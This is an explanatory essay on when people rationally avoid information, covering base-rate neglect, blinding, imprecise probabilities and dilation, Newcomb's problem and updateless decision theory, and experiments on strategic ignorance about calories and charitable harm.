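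### When the whole truth is safe

Overreaction does the most harm when the evidence is ambiguous. In the medical example, if the test still detected 90% of cases, a lower false-positive rate would help even a patient who ignores base rates. With a false-positive rate below about 3.6%, she does better with the test than without it. At 1%, her expected loss is 0.48. A perfect test would reduce it to 0.2, because the result would settle whether she is ill, and ignoring the base rate would no longer matter.

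Bißbort, Heyen and Shayegh (2026), in *Inform and Persuade*, find the same pattern in a model of expert advice. A well-meaning expert chooses what evidence to produce for someone who must decide between a safe and a risky option. This person either overlooks something relevant to the decision or updates incorrectly. If the distortion is moderate and preserves the order of beliefs, partial information can be worse than none, but full disclosure is always best.

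*Inform and persuade* illustrates the expert's problem with vivax malaria, which can relapse because dormant parasites survive in the liver. Some drugs clear these parasites but can destroy the red blood cells of patients with an inherited enzyme deficiency. Clinicians can check for the deficiency with a moderately accurate test that needs only a basic laboratory, or a much more accurate one that needs specialised equipment. If a patient is likely to misjudge an uncertain result, a clinic that can't afford the better test may have reason not to test at all.

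Full disclosure did not help the drinker because her two selves disagreed about whether to drink even when they agreed about the odds. Better evidence can clear up a misunderstanding, but it may not resolve a conflict between their aims.

The opposite can happen if people distort their beliefs for comfort. *Blackwell Monotonicity and Motivated Reasoning* (Deimen and Rivera Mora, 2026) models a person as two selves with identical preferences. The first self understands the evidence and chooses what the second believes, and the second acts on that belief. Beliefs can be pleasant or painful in themselves. If the first self can choose any belief, more information never makes the person worse off, because the first self can weigh comfort against the harm of a misinformed act.

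Real people can't believe just anything. Deimen and Rivera Mora show that more information is beneficial in every decision only if ruling out more possibilities never narrows the range of beliefs a person can adopt. This condition fails for a natural kind of reasoner, who can deny whatever is uncertain but accepts what has been proved. For example, a patient with a 50% chance of an untreatable illness might get 1 unit of comfort if she is sure that she is healthy. She keeps that belief and the full unit after an inconclusive test, but a conclusive test leaves her with half a unit on average. Partial information is safe for her and full information is harmful, which is the reverse of the result about expert advice. So an earlier self needs to know why her later self would misread the evidence, as well as how badly.

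### Correcting the later self

An obvious reply to Neth is that the later self can learn to reason better. A laboratory could print on each positive result that only one in twelve people with that result is ill. This might well prevent the needless surgery, but it would only bring the expected loss back to 1, so the patient would still have no reason to take the test. Ann has more to gain from training. If it reduces her chance of overreacting from 20% to 10%, the value of watching the first flip rises from −0.13 to +0.10, and she should watch. Training weakens the case for choosing not to learn, but some of that case remains because she can't be certain the training will work when it matters.

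Another reply is that a person can measure her bias and allow for it. *Bias detection via signaling* describes how an observer can measure someone's bias by sending her carefully designed signals and watching what she does. Each test shows whether her bias is above or below some level, so it can halve the range of possible values. Ten tests would narrow that range to about a thousandth of its original width.

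Once the patient who ignores base rates knows her bias, she can arrange for evidence that her later self will respond to correctly. She could ask the laboratory to run the test twice and report a positive result only if both runs are positive. If the errors in the two runs are independent, such a report means a 45% chance of illness, so surgery is the right response. Her expected loss falls to 0.55, compared with 1 without any test. But if something about her body causes false positives, it may cause them in both runs. And a bias that she measured by answering questions about coins while calm may be much worse when she is waiting for a diagnosis.

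### Blinding

Researchers often guard against their own biases by hiding information from themselves. In a clinical trial, the doctors who assess patients' recovery may not know who received the drug. Some physicists add a secret number to their data and remove it only after they have decided how to analyse them, so that they can't steer the analysis towards the answer they expect. In both cases, the researchers choose not to know before they have seen anything that could bias them. *Models of Deliberate Ignorance in Individual Choice*, by Brown and Walasek, distinguishes ignorance that improves decisions in this way from ignorance that protects comfortable or consistent beliefs.

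Neth explains the blind marking of student papers in the same way. Suppose a teacher knows that George got an A on his first paper. This is some evidence that his second is good too, and it is especially useful when the teacher is unsure what to make of the second paper, but she may give it too much weight. If the harm from a wrong grade rises with the square of the error, as in the earlier example of the researcher, seeing George's name does more harm than good once she gives it more than twice the weight it deserves.

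Self-distrust is only one reason for blinding. Patients in a trial may report feeling better because they know they have received the drug, and blinding them guards against their expectations rather than the researcher's. Blind marking also reassures students that the teacher has no favourites. Blinding most clearly protects a researcher from her own judgement when nobody else would have used the hidden information against her, as when a physicist working alone conceals the real numbers from herself.

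Neth suggests that the same fear of overreacting explains some everyday refusals to learn. A patient may skip a routine blood test because a harmless rise within the normal range would look like a trend and lead to more tests. An investor may stop checking her portfolio every day because she would trade on small fluctuations. A woman may avoid a manipulative acquaintance even if everything he says is true, because he chooses what to say for its effect on her. Neth concedes that other explanations, such as a dislike of bad news, are possible, and does not conclusively rule them out.

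Blinding usually sacrifices less than these refusals because it is temporary. The doctor records her assessment and then finds out who received the drug, so she lacks the information only while it could distort her judgement. Blinding works only if the record is final. A teacher who can revise her grades after seeing the names will be just as tempted to help George as if she had known his name from the start.

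## Decision rules under which new information overturns a good plan

The patient who ignores base rates loses by taking the test because she draws the wrong conclusion from it. But even if a person's present and future selves want the same things and update by conditionalization, they can disagree about what to do if they don't choose by ordinary expected utility. This can happen to people who lack precise probabilities and judge acts by the worst case, and to people who treat their own choices as evidence about what someone has predicted.

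### A fair coin and an unknown claim

Some philosophers and economists hold that a person who knows nothing about a question shouldn't assign a single probability to any answer. They represent her beliefs by the set of every probability that her evidence allows, an approach known as imprecise probabilities. For a claim from a branch of chemistry she has never heard of, the set might run from 0 to 1. For heads on a coin that she knows is fair, it contains only 1/2.

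When a person considers a set of probabilities, an act may have a range of expected utilities. A cautious person can rank acts by the lowest value in the range, a rule that economists call maxmin expected utility. When the set contains only one probability, the rule is the same as ordinary expected utility.

Suppose this person can bet on the fair coin, winning 2 on heads and losing 1 on tails. The bet is worth 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and declining is worth 0, so she plans to accept.

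The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* describes the philosopher Roger White's way of upsetting such a plan. A friend who knows whether the chemical claim is true paints over the coin to hide which side is heads. He writes the claim on one side and its denial on the other, putting the true one on the heads side. He then tosses the coin, and she can look at the sentence on top before deciding whether to bet.

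If she sees the claim, she knows the coin landed heads if the claim is true and tails if it is false, so her probability of heads must equal her probability of the claim, x. If she sees the denial, her probability of heads must be 1 − x. Since x could be anything from 0 to 1, her probability of heads spreads from exactly 1/2 to that whole range, whichever sentence she sees. Philosophers call this dilation.

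In the worst case, the bet now loses 1 for certain, so she declines it and gets 0. She knows beforehand that she will decline whatever she sees, so she would pay up to 0.5 to keep the coin covered. She would do this even though her earlier and later selves have the same tastes and use the same rule, and she has updated every probability in her set correctly.

Looking does harm only if she is uncertain enough about the claim that her range for x extends below 1/3 or above 2/3. If she puts x between 0.4 and 0.6, the bet is worth at least 3 × 0.4 − 1 = 0.2 after she looks, so she still accepts it.

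White thinks the example counts against imprecise probabilities, because the sentence on top seems irrelevant to how a fair coin landed. Also, since she can foresee that her probability of heads will run from 0 to 1, the reflection principle seems to require that it already does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that each probability in her set satisfies reflection, because x and 1 − x average 1/2. It also compares her to a group of people who each have a different precise opinion about the claim. They would all start at 1/2 for heads and disagree after seeing the sentence, but none would have reasoned badly.

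That seems a good defence of her beliefs, but it doesn't justify her choice. Under the worst-case rule, the most pessimistic member of the group decides, and which member that is depends on the sentence on top. If it is the claim, the decision falls to someone who thinks the claim is false, and if it is the denial, to someone who thinks the claim is true. Before she looks, neither objects to the bet, because each expects to lose if one sentence is on top and win if the other is.

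### The doctor who disregards an address

Grünwald and Halpern (2004) describe a more practical case in *When Ignorance is Bliss*. A doctor who has to decide whether a patient has flu or tuberculosis learns the patient's address. Tuberculosis may be more common in some neighbourhoods, but she has no idea which ones or by how much.

Suppose one in three patients with these symptoms has tuberculosis, there are two neighbourhoods, and the doctor only wants to get the diagnosis right. If she ignores the address, she diagnoses flu and is wrong a third of the time. If she considers every possible link between address and disease, her probability of tuberculosis ranges from 0 to 1 whichever neighbourhood the patient lives in. Under the worst-case rule, she then chooses a diagnosis by tossing a coin and is wrong half the time.

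Grünwald and Halpern prove that when any link between address and disease is possible, no way of using the address has a better worst case, judged before the doctor learns it, than ignoring it. For example, a doctor who diagnosed tuberculosis in the first neighbourhood and flu in the second would be wrong every time if all the tuberculosis patients lived in the second and all the flu patients in the first.

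As long as this doctor can make the same diagnosis after hearing the patient's address, she has a reason to avoid hearing it only if she expects to abandon her original plan afterwards. The same is true of the coin, where she can still take the bet after she looks but no longer wants to.

Disregarding the address also stops making sense once the doctor has evidence about the link. Grünwald and Halpern consider starting with all possible links treated as equally likely, for convenience, and then updating by Bayes' rule. With the figures above, one earlier tuberculosis patient from the same neighbourhood would raise the doctor's probability that the next patient from there has tuberculosis from 1/3 to 0.4. They show that with only a few cases this method can do worse than disregarding the address, because the starting assumption was arbitrary. As records accumulate, it does almost as well as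 disregarding the address in the worst case and much better in most others.

### When more information is always welcome

The person with the coin violates dynamic consistency, because she doesn't carry out the plan she judged best beforehand. She does satisfy another principle, which decision theorists call consequentialism, because once informed she compares the options she still has, without regard to what she planned or what might have happened instead. People who maximize ordinary expected utility satisfy both principles. People whose preferences are sensitive to ambiguity, meaning a lack of precise probabilities, have to give up one of them.

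Galanis (2021), in *Dynamic consistency, valuable information and subjective beliefs*, identifies which part of dynamic consistency makes information valuable. Suppose two acts have the same payoffs unless some event E occurs. Dynamic consistency then has two halves:

- if she prefers the first act beforehand, she also prefers it on learning that E has occurred
- if she prefers the first act on learning that E has occurred, she also prefers it beforehand

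Galanis proves that a person always welcomes more information if and only if the second half holds. The proof assumes that her preferences are convex (roughly, that she likes to spread her risks) and that choosing an act never makes her like it less.

The second half keeps the informed self from choosing anything the earlier self would regret. Galanis illustrates a violation with an urn based on one by Daniel Ellsberg, who used such urns to show that people prefer known odds. The urn holds 120 balls. Forty are black, and the other 80 are red or yellow in unknown proportions. To win a prize, a person can bet that a ball drawn from the urn is red or yellow, which has a probability of exactly 2/3, or that it is black or yellow, which has a probability between 1/3 and 1. Under the worst-case rule, she prefers to bet on red or yellow.

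Suppose she first learns whether the ball is yellow. If it is, both bets win. If it isn't, only red and black remain, and the probability of red is between 0 and 2/3, while that of black is between 1/3 and 1. She now prefers the bet on black. So if she accepts the information, she will in effect have bet on black or yellow, and her guaranteed chance of winning falls from 2/3 to 1/3.

Galanis also proposes a weaker standard, under which information is weakly valuable if a person would want to mix at least a small share of what she would get by learning more into what she would get by learning less. Some ambiguity-averse people meet this standard even though they would refuse the information outright. The worst-case chooser at the urn does not meet it, because moving a tenth of her stake to black or yellow would lower her guaranteed expected share of the prize from 0.67 to 0.63.

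Information can be unsafe even when she knows how likely each message is. Galanis also gives an example of this, and the coin is another, since each sentence has a probability of exactly 1/2 of landing on top. Whether the information is safe depends on how widely her probabilities spread after the message.

A person can depart from expected utility and still always want more information. *Preference for Information and Dynamic Consistency* (Grant, Kajii and Polak, 1999) gives the conditions under which a dynamically consistent person always prefers more informative signals. These conditions do not imply the independence axiom, the assumption of expected utility theory that mixing two options with the same third option never changes which one a person prefers.

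### Defending the worst-case chooser

One defence is to accept that the person with the coin refuses information but deny that this is irrational. The economist Marciano Siniscalchi treats people like her as consistent planners, who choose the best plan they will actually follow, like the sophisticated agent with present bias. She can't count on her informed self to bet, so her best available plan is to keep the coin covered.

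The economists Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein object that aversion to information is an unattractive feature in a theory of rational choice. Consistent planning answers only part of this objection. It is a sensible response to a problem with her rule, but someone who doubts the rule will ask why she should keep it when looking at a coin leaves her 0.5 worse off.

Hill (2020), in *Dynamic consistency and ambiguity*, argues that someone with ambiguity-sensitive preferences can be dynamically consistent. A person plans for the messages she actually expects, and agreeing to receive information changes what she expects. Hill argues that she should therefore judge each option by the beliefs she would have immediately after choosing it. Judged this way, information never harms a dynamically consistent person if agreeing to receive it adds no probabilities to the set that represents her beliefs.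 If it does add some, she will refuse the information in some decisions.

In Hill's example, an investor is considering a company that is testing a drug. She knows that the drug has a 1/3 chance of a regular cure rate, but has no probabilities for a good or a bad one. She expects to learn whether the rate is regular, and someone offers to tell her whether it is bad. If she would still learn whether it is regular, she keeps her probability of 1/3 and accepts the offer. If she would learn only whether it is bad, her probability of a regular rate might widen from 1/3 to a range of 2/15 to 4/5, and she may refuse. Hill concludes that such a person turns down information only when accepting it means losing other information that she expected to receive, so the information she turns down is not free.

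This explains the investor's refusal well, but the coin is harder to explain. Hill's version of dynamic consistency leaves someone who agrees to look at the coin two options. She can have no idea whether it landed heads as soon as she agrees to look, just as she will have no idea after seeing either sentence. But she knows that the coin is fair, and agreeing to look can't have changed that. Or she can settle on a single probability for the claim, although she knows no more chemistry than before. Both options restore consistency by giving her beliefs that her evidence doesn't support.

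Another possibility is to change the rule for choosing. *Can free evidence be bad?*, by Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele, considers several rules for people with imprecise probabilities, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports their suggestion that part of Good's theorem survives for such people. A more permissive rule, for example, would allow any act that is best according to at least one probability in the set. After seeing the claim, the person with the coin could then still bet, because the bet is best if x is above 1/3, but she could also decline. Looking would no longer have to leave her worse off, though it still might if she cannot know which permitted act her later self will pick.

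### A predictor and a look inside the box

Precise probabilities don't always prevent the problem either. Isaacs and Levinstein's *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* gives the standard rules of Newcomb's problem, a philosophical puzzle. A person faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing, and she can take both boxes or only the opaque one. A highly reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if he predicted that she would take only that one, and left it empty if he predicted that she would take both.

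Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever choice a person makes, and that she values money in proportion to its amount. What she should do depends on how she uses the predictor's record. Evidential decision theory judges an act by how good the news would be that one had chosen it. It gives an act a the value

Σ_s P(s | a) u(a, s),

which differs from the formula in the proof of Good's theorem only in that the probability of each state now depends on the act. Taking one box is evidence that the predictor put the million there, so it is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Taking both is evidence that he did not, so it is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000. An evidential decision theorist takes one box.

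Now suppose she can look inside the opaque box before choosing. Her choice is then no longer evidence about what the box contains, because she already knows. Whether she sees the million or an empty box, taking both boxes brings her $1,000 more, so she takes both.

If the predictor is as accurate about people who look, he will nearly always have foreseen this and left the box empty. Someone who looks can therefore expect 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. An evidential decision theorist who foresees her own choice would pay up to $979,000 to avoid looking.

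Not looking would still be better if the predictor were much less accurate about people who look. If he were right about them only half the time, she would expect $501,000 from looking, compared with $990,000 from not looking. She would gain by looking only if he were wrong about them almost 99% of the time.

How well she can see matters much more. Suppose the opaque box has a dirty window that gives the right impression 99% of the time, and its errors are unrelated to her choice. If the box looks full, the probability that it is full is 0.9999 if she takes one box, but only 0.5 if she takes both, because the predictor's record is then as strong evidence against the million as her glimpse is for it. She still prefers one box, by about $499,000. If the box looks empty, she also takes one, since the chance that it is full is then 0.5, compared with about 1 in 10,000 if she takes both. Strong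 evidence about the contents therefore does her no harm. Her choice would change only if the view were wrong less than about once in 100,000 times, and that near-certainty would cost her almost a million dollars.

Causal decision theory judges an act only by what it causes. Since neither choice can change what is in the boxes, a causal decision theorist takes both and expects $11,000 whether or not she looks. Looking does her no harm because she has no better plan for it to overturn. An evidential decision theorist might consider this a weak reason to favor causal decision theory.

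Good's theorem doesn't apply here, because it requires act-state independence. For the evidential decision theorist, looking changes what she will choose, and her choice is evidence about what the predictor put in the box. She updates correctly when she sees the money, and she still wants money just as much. Her earlier and later selves disagree about what to choose because, once she has seen the money, her choice no longer gives her evidence about what is in the box.

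### Keeping to the plan

In both cases, the person would lose nothing by looking if she then did what she had planned. The philosopher Edward McClennen defended this approach in 1990. He called it resolute choice, which means acting on an earlier plan even though one's present preferences, taken on their own, would favour something else. A resolute person reads the sentence on the coin and takes the bet anyway, a plan worth 0.5 to her beforehand. In the other case, she looks into the box and still leaves the $1,000 behind.

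McClennen's solution keeps dynamic consistency and gives up consequentialism, while Siniscalchi's consistent planners do the opposite. Under McClennen's solution, agents also no longer pay to avoid information. The next table gives the expected winnings in Newcomb's problem, as judged before looking.

| Plan | Chance that the box is full | Expected winnings |
|---|---|---|
| Don't look, take one box | 99% | $990,000 |
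| Don't look, take both | 1% | $11,000 |
| Look, then take both | 1% | $11,000 |
| Look, then take one box whatever is in it | 99% | $990,000 |

Updateless decision theory, which the computer scientist Wei Dai proposed in 2009, reaches similar conclusions without relying on an earlier decision. An updateless agent chooses a policy, which assigns an act to everything she might observe. She ranks policies by their expected utility from the prior standpoint, meaning by the probabilities she had before observing anything. If π(e) is the act that policy π assigns to observation e, and e(s) is what she would observe in state s, she chooses the policy that maximises

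Σ_s P(s | π) u(π(e(s)), s).

Her policy can assign different acts to different observations, so what she sees can still affect what she does. But she doesn't use her observations to rank the policies again.

A resolute person keeps to a plan she adopted, whereas an updateless agent follows the policy she would have judged best in advance, even if she never considered it. If an updateless agent came across two open boxes without warning and only then heard about the predictor, she would have no plan to keep, but she would still leave the $1,000.

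An updateless agent can also benefit slightly from looking, by choosing a policy that depends on what she sees. Under the last plan in the table, the predictor is wrong one time in a hundred, and she leaves with an empty box when she could have had $1,000. Suppose he fills the box exactly when he predicts that she would leave the $1,000 on seeing the million. She can then take one box if it is full and both if it is empty. This policy is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010, which is $10 more than the last plan.

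### Acting against one's present judgment

The main objection to both approaches is that the informed self gives up $1,000 for nothing. She can see a million dollars in one box and the $1,000 in the other, and the million will stay there whatever she does. A critic can grant that being the kind of person who leaves the $1,000 is profitable, since the predictor rewards such people, without granting that leaving it is rational once the million is in the box. If someone paid people to believe that the earth is flat, the belief would be profitable but still unreasonable.

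Defenders of the plan reply that the critic evaluates the choice too late. The informed self is looking at a million dollars because the predictor foresaw that she would not take the extra $1,000. People who would reconsider on seeing the million nearly always find the box empty, so a policy of reconsidering gives them less of what they want. On this view, a person should ask which way of responding to what she sees is best, not only which act is best given what she now sees. The critic and the defender agree about the sums of money but disagree about whether rationality is a matter of choosing the best act or the best policy.

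Sticking to a good plan is harder to defend when the agent knows that she will no longer benefit from it. In a puzzle known as counterfactual mugging, a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, he asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, he gives her $10,000, but only if he predicts that she would have paid on tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. Once she learns that the coin landed tails, she knows that paying will bring her nothing. An updateless agent pays anyway, because she follows the policy that was best before the toss. In Newcomb's problem, an agent who leaves the $1,000 can at least point to the million she receives. An agent who pays the $100 has no such gain to point to, and many people who would leave the $1,000 might reasonably refuse to pay.

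Keeping to the plan is easiest to defend in the case of the coin with the claim on it. The informed self who declines the bet has no reason to think it will lose. She declines because she can't rule out that the claim is false, and if the denial had been on top, she would have declined because she couldn't rule out that the claim is true. If both informed selves decline, together they give up 0.5 whether or not the claim is true. A resolute person who notices this can take the bet without ignoring anything she has learned about the coin. With Newcomb's boxes, by contrast, the informed self knows exactly what she is giving up.

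Resolute choice is also easier to justify here than for someone with present bias. The drinker could read the leaflet, learn that the risk is 0.4 and keep to her morning plan of abstaining, but her evening self would have to give up a drink it wants to serve another self's priorities. In the coin case, the two selves have the same priorities, so the informed self who keeps to the plan only has to accept a different standpoint for pursuing her own aims.

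Even so, a person should sometimes abandon a plan because of what she learns. If the friend lets slip that the coin has tails on both sides, she should refuse the bet, because she made her plan for a fair coin. In theory, an updateless agent would have assigned an act to this observation too, but no real person can list everything she might observe. She therefore has to distinguish news that her plan allowed for from news that shows the plan rested on a mistake. Someone who wants to abandon a plan may find it easy to treat any news as evidence of a mistake.

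She must also be able to carry out the plan. If she is only 90% sure that she will still bet after looking at the coin, looking is worth 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 to her, compared with 0.5 if she keeps it covered. Knowing which sentence is on top is of no other use to her, so even a small doubt about her resolve is a reason not to look. If that knowledge were worth more than 0.05 to her for some other purpose, she should look and rely on her resolve.

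## What experiments and field studies show about choosing not to know

A refusal to learn looks much the same whatever the reason for it. Someone who leaves a leaflet about drinking unread may be restraining her later self, but she may also dread the answer or want to drink with a clear conscience. If she is restraining her later self, three things should be true: she expects to want something later that she doesn't want now, the information would encourage her to act on that desire, and she stops refusing the information if she finds another way to control her later behavior.

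One version of the drinker illustrates the third sign. She thought there was a 10% chance that the drink was nearly harmless (θ = 0.1), but leaving the leaflet unread was still better for her by 0.05. If she gets a cabinet that she can lock in the morning for the whole evening, she can read the leaflet, lock the drink away if the risk is above 0.3 and enjoy it if the risk is 0.1. This is worth 0.1 × 0.5 × (3 − 1) = 0.10, so she now wants to read the leaflet. Someone who dreads bad news would leave it unread with or without a lock, and someone looking for an excuse to drink would have no use for the lock.

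| Reason for refusing | Which self wants ignorance | Effect of ignorance on the tempting act | Response to the offer of a lock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-restraint | the earlier self | less of it | accepts the lock and the information |
| Excuse | the self about to act | more of it | declines the lock |
| Dread | any self that would feel the fear | could go either way | still refuses the information |

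A person can have more than one of these reasons. A study also has to make the information free, since someone who skips an expensive test may just be saving money.

### Foreseeing the temptation to look

Researchers can observe foresight by asking people today which options they want to have tomorrow. Roy-Chowdhury (2023), in *Temptation to Consume Information*, did this with 673 American adults recruited online. In the first session they did a short task for $1.40 and could then claim a $4 bonus. For a minority (in fact 15%), claiming the bonus would cut a charity donation by $15. Nobody knew who was in this minority, and 91% claimed it. They then learned that in a second session, a day or two later, a virtual envelope could show whether their choice had cost the charity anything. Opening it would cost between 25 cents and $1.

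Before the first session ended, they ranked three arrangements, or menus, for the second:

- no envelope
- an envelope that they could open or leave closed
- an envelope that opened automatically

A person who doesn't want the news and expects to avoid it easily has no reason to prefer the first menu to the second, since she can leave the envelope closed. If she prefers the first, she expects the offer itself to be bad for her. Participants had to repeat the task to confirm each strict preference, which was meant to discourage careless answers.

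Of the 662 people in the analysis, 325 (49%) ranked having no envelope above both other menus. Roy-Chowdhury describes them as tempted by information they do not want. When asked how much money, up to 50 cents, they would give up to keep their first choice from swapping with their second, 141 of them named a positive amount. Of these, 109 (16% of the whole sample) also ranked having the choice above automatic opening. The other 32 had no preference between those two menus, perhaps because they expected to give in or to find resisting very hard.

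Roy-Chowdhury interprets the rankings with a model by the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, in which a temptation can be costly even to someone who resists it. Suppose a person expects to resist with probability r, seeing the news would be a loss of L by her present standards, and resisting takes an effort of C. Removing the envelope is then worth

(1 − r)L + rC.

In the second session, half the participants got the choice regardless of how they had ranked the menus. Only about four (3%) of the 134 tempted people in that half paid to look. In the larger tempted group, those who put a positive price on avoiding the choice valued avoiding it at 20 cents on average. If a 3% chance of giving in were their only reason, seeing the news would have to be as bad as losing nearly $7, which is more than the bonus itself. So either resisting was unpleasant or they overestimated their chance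 of giving in.

About half of the people who explained why they didn't want the choice of whether to find out mentioned the strain of having it. One wrote, "I'd rather not know and not have to make the decision." The others seemed to fear that they would look at the information.

Roy-Chowdhury also measured how long people took to decide about the envelope. Tempted people who saw no difference between having the choice and automatic opening took 18 seconds on average, and the other tempted people took 13. Tempted people who took 10 seconds longer had given a price about 70% higher the day before, on average. This suggests that people foresaw how hard resisting would be, but indecision can also slow a decision. Two of the three groups who had wanted to keep their options open took even longer, at 22 and 26 seconds.

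The experiment also tested the effect of partial news. Some participants knew they would automatically learn whether their chance of having cost the charity money was zero or 20%, and could avoid only the final answer. Roy-Chowdhury concludes that this weakened people's wish to commit to ignorance, but the evidence is thin. The main tempted group was about the same size in both conditions (38% and 39%). The smaller tempted group fell from 13% to 8%, but that difference could easily be chance when there are thirteen possible rankings to compare.

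These participants had already taken the bonus, so nothing in the envelope could change what they did next. Their comments were mostly about wanting to think well of their choice or not to think about it. The study therefore can't show people using ignorance to restrain some other behaviour, but it does show that they foresee a temptation to look. This supports one assumption behind the drinker's problem, that her evening self would like to open the leaflet and her morning self knows it. The study also suggests that she might manage to leave it closed, although these participants had to pay to look and she could open the leaflet for free.

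Roy-Chowdhury adapted the method from a 2018 experiment by the economist Séverine Toussaert, in which people doing a tedious task could give up some of their earnings to read a distracting story. About a quarter of them ranked the menus the same way as the main tempted group. Reading could affect their work only by distracting them, because the story contained no information about whether the work was worth doing.

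### Ignorance as an excuse

In experiments with food, people can act on what they learn. Thunström, Nordström and colleagues (2013), in *Strategic Self-Ignorance*, invited 148 people in Stockholm to a lunch where they chose between chicken with bulgur and roast beef with noodles. The diners knew that one meal had 900 calories and the other 490, but not which was which. After choosing, a control group learned that the chicken had 900 calories. The other 93 diners could pick up a sheet with this information or a blank one, and 54 (58%) took the blank sheet. Everyone could then switch meals, and the researchers weighed the leftovers.

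Ignorance mattered most for people who had first chosen the chicken, since they had something unwelcome to learn. Those who could avoid the information ate 676 calories on average, compared with 558 in the control group. Within the group that had the choice, people who took the blank sheet ate 798 calories and people who took the information ate 546. Part of this 252-calorie gap may reflect other differences between the people who made each choice. But if those who chose the information ate as much as they would have if someone had told them, the 118-calorie difference between the choice and control groups implies that ignorance led people who took the blank sheet to eat about 230 calories more.

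This is the opposite of what Carrillo and Mariotti describe, where people stay ignorant to consume less. Thunström and colleagues explain it with a model in which a present-biased person feels guilty when she eats more than she thinks she should, and not knowing what she is eating reduces the guilt.

Suppose someone is about to order a dessert that gives her 3 units of pleasure. It is equally likely to be light, with no later harm, or rich, with 5 units. Her β is 0.5, so she counts the harm as 2.5. The day before, she would have said that a rich dessert wasn't worth eating, and if she knowingly eats one, she feels 1 unit of guilt.

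If she asks the waiter, she eats a light dessert and gets 3, but refuses a rich one because 3 − 2.5 − 1 is negative. Asking is therefore worth 1.5 on average. If she doesn't ask and ignorance removes all her guilt, she eats the dessert whatever it is and gets an average of 3 − 0.5 × 2.5 = 1.75, so she doesn't ask. By the previous day's standards, which give the harm its full weight relative to the pleasure, asking is worth 1.5 and not asking only 3 − 0.5 × 5 = 0.5. The self at the table gains 0.25 from ignorance but loses 1 by the earlier self's standards, and the later self suffers the harm if the dessert is rich.

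Ignorance works as an excuse only if it relieves enough of her guilt. If she felt half a unit of guilt for eating something with a 50% chance of being rich, not asking would be worth only 1.25, so she would ask. Thunström and colleagues prove that in their model information is always worth having if ignorance does not relieve guilt. They also assume the person is naive and treats each lapse as a one-off. She needs no foresight to refuse the information, because the self that refuses it is the one that wants to eat.

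Thunström and colleagues based their design on experiments about fairness to other people. In a 2007 study by Dana and colleagues, 74% of people dividing money chose the fairer split when they knew how their choice would affect the recipient. When they could avoid finding out, only 47% both found out and chose the fairer split. Thunström and colleagues treat a person's future self as the recipient. The comparison fits the dessert example well, since in both cases someone avoids learning about a harm so that she can do what she already wanted to do.

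The evidence that present bias explains this is much weaker. The researchers estimated each person's β from hypothetical choices about money, and the average was almost exactly 1, which means no present bias on average. Among all 79 people analyzed, β had no clear connection with choosing the blank sheet. The predicted connection appeared only after the researchers dropped five people with extreme values. In that smaller sample, smokers were 39 percentage points more likely than others to choose the blank sheet, which fits the suspicion that smokers avoid facts for comfort.

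### The Copenhagen follow-up

Nordström, Thunström and colleagues (2020), in *Strategic ignorance of health risk*, repeated the experiment with 201 adults in Copenhagen and improved it in two ways. Dividers hid the diners' choices from one another, and a third group never learned which meal was which. This time the beef meal had more calories than the chicken (890 versus 500). Of the 96 people who could choose whether to know, 44 (46%) chose not to. The next table shows what the people who first chose the beef ate.

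| Group | People | Average calories eaten |
|---|---|---|
| Told which meal was which | 26 | 458 |
| Free to find out or not | 59 | 585 |
| of whom chose to know | 34 | 544 |
| of whom chose not to know | 25 | 642 |
| Never told | 36 | 608 |

People who could avoid the information ate about as much as people who were given none, while those who were told outright ate about a quarter less.

Not knowing the calorie content might lead people who had chosen the lighter meal, chicken, to eat less, because they might fear it was the heavier one. Chicken eaters who chose not to know ate 315 calories, compared with 390 for those who chose to know. But among chicken eaters who did not make that choice, those who were told ate 345 calories and those who were not told ate 360. The 75-calorie gap between the first two groups therefore probably reflects differences between the people who chose to know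 and those who chose not to, or chance in groups of fewer than twenty, more than any effect of ignorance.

Nordström and colleagues found no reliable connection between refusing the calorie information and either present bias or scores on a self-control questionnaire. They propose a different motive, based on the theory of optimal expectations by the economists Markus Brunnermeier and Jonathan Parker. In this theory, people choose optimistic beliefs because hope is pleasant, and accept somewhat worse decisions in exchange. Someone who doesn't know which meal has more calories can persuade herself that hers has fewer. Diners who had refused the information later guessed that their meal contained 550 calories on average, while those who were never offered it guessed 650.

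Nordström and colleagues' conclusion that only this theory can fully explain their findings seems too strong. They asked for the guesses after the meal, when a person who had eaten a lot would be glad to think the meal was light. The diners may have adopted the belief to excuse what they had already done. Many also gave figures other than 500 or 890, although they had heard both numbers, so the guesses are a rough measure of what they believed.

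Whether to make calorie labels harder to ignore depends partly on why people ignore them. Nordström and colleagues point out that forcing the information on people could leave them worse off if they had chosen to avoid it after weighing a pleasant hope against its later consequences, but could help them if they were avoiding it through lack of self-control. An unavoidable label might also weaken the restraint of someone like the drinker.

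### Protecting a craving

The same person might use ignorance to keep to a diet on one occasion and to break it on another. Writing for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Kaitlin Woolley gives an example of each. Not knowing which cakes a bakery has can prevent a craving and make it easier to keep to a health goal. But someone celebrating a promotion, who already wants the chocolate cake, may avoid its calorie count so that her health goal doesn't stop her wanting it.

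Nordström and colleagues report that in one of Woolley and Risen's hypothetical restaurant scenarios, 63% of people chose not to learn a dessert's calories. When these people were told the number anyway, they were more likely to order the dessert than people who had asked for the number. This suggests that refusal is most common among people who already want the dessert badly. Because people chose for themselves whether to ask, the comparison doesn't show how not knowing the calories affected what they ordered.

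*Hiding from the Truth* (Woolley and Risen, 2021) reports seven main studies with 4,271 participants. More people avoided useful information when they had what the paper calls cover, meaning another feature of the choice that they could give as their reason. The idea comes from earlier research, described by Chicago Booth, in which participants chose between two rooms in which to watch a film, one of them with a person in a wheelchair. When both rooms showed the same film, choosing the other room plainly meant avoiding that person. When the films differed, participants could attribute their choice to the film, but the researchers found that they were avoiding the person.

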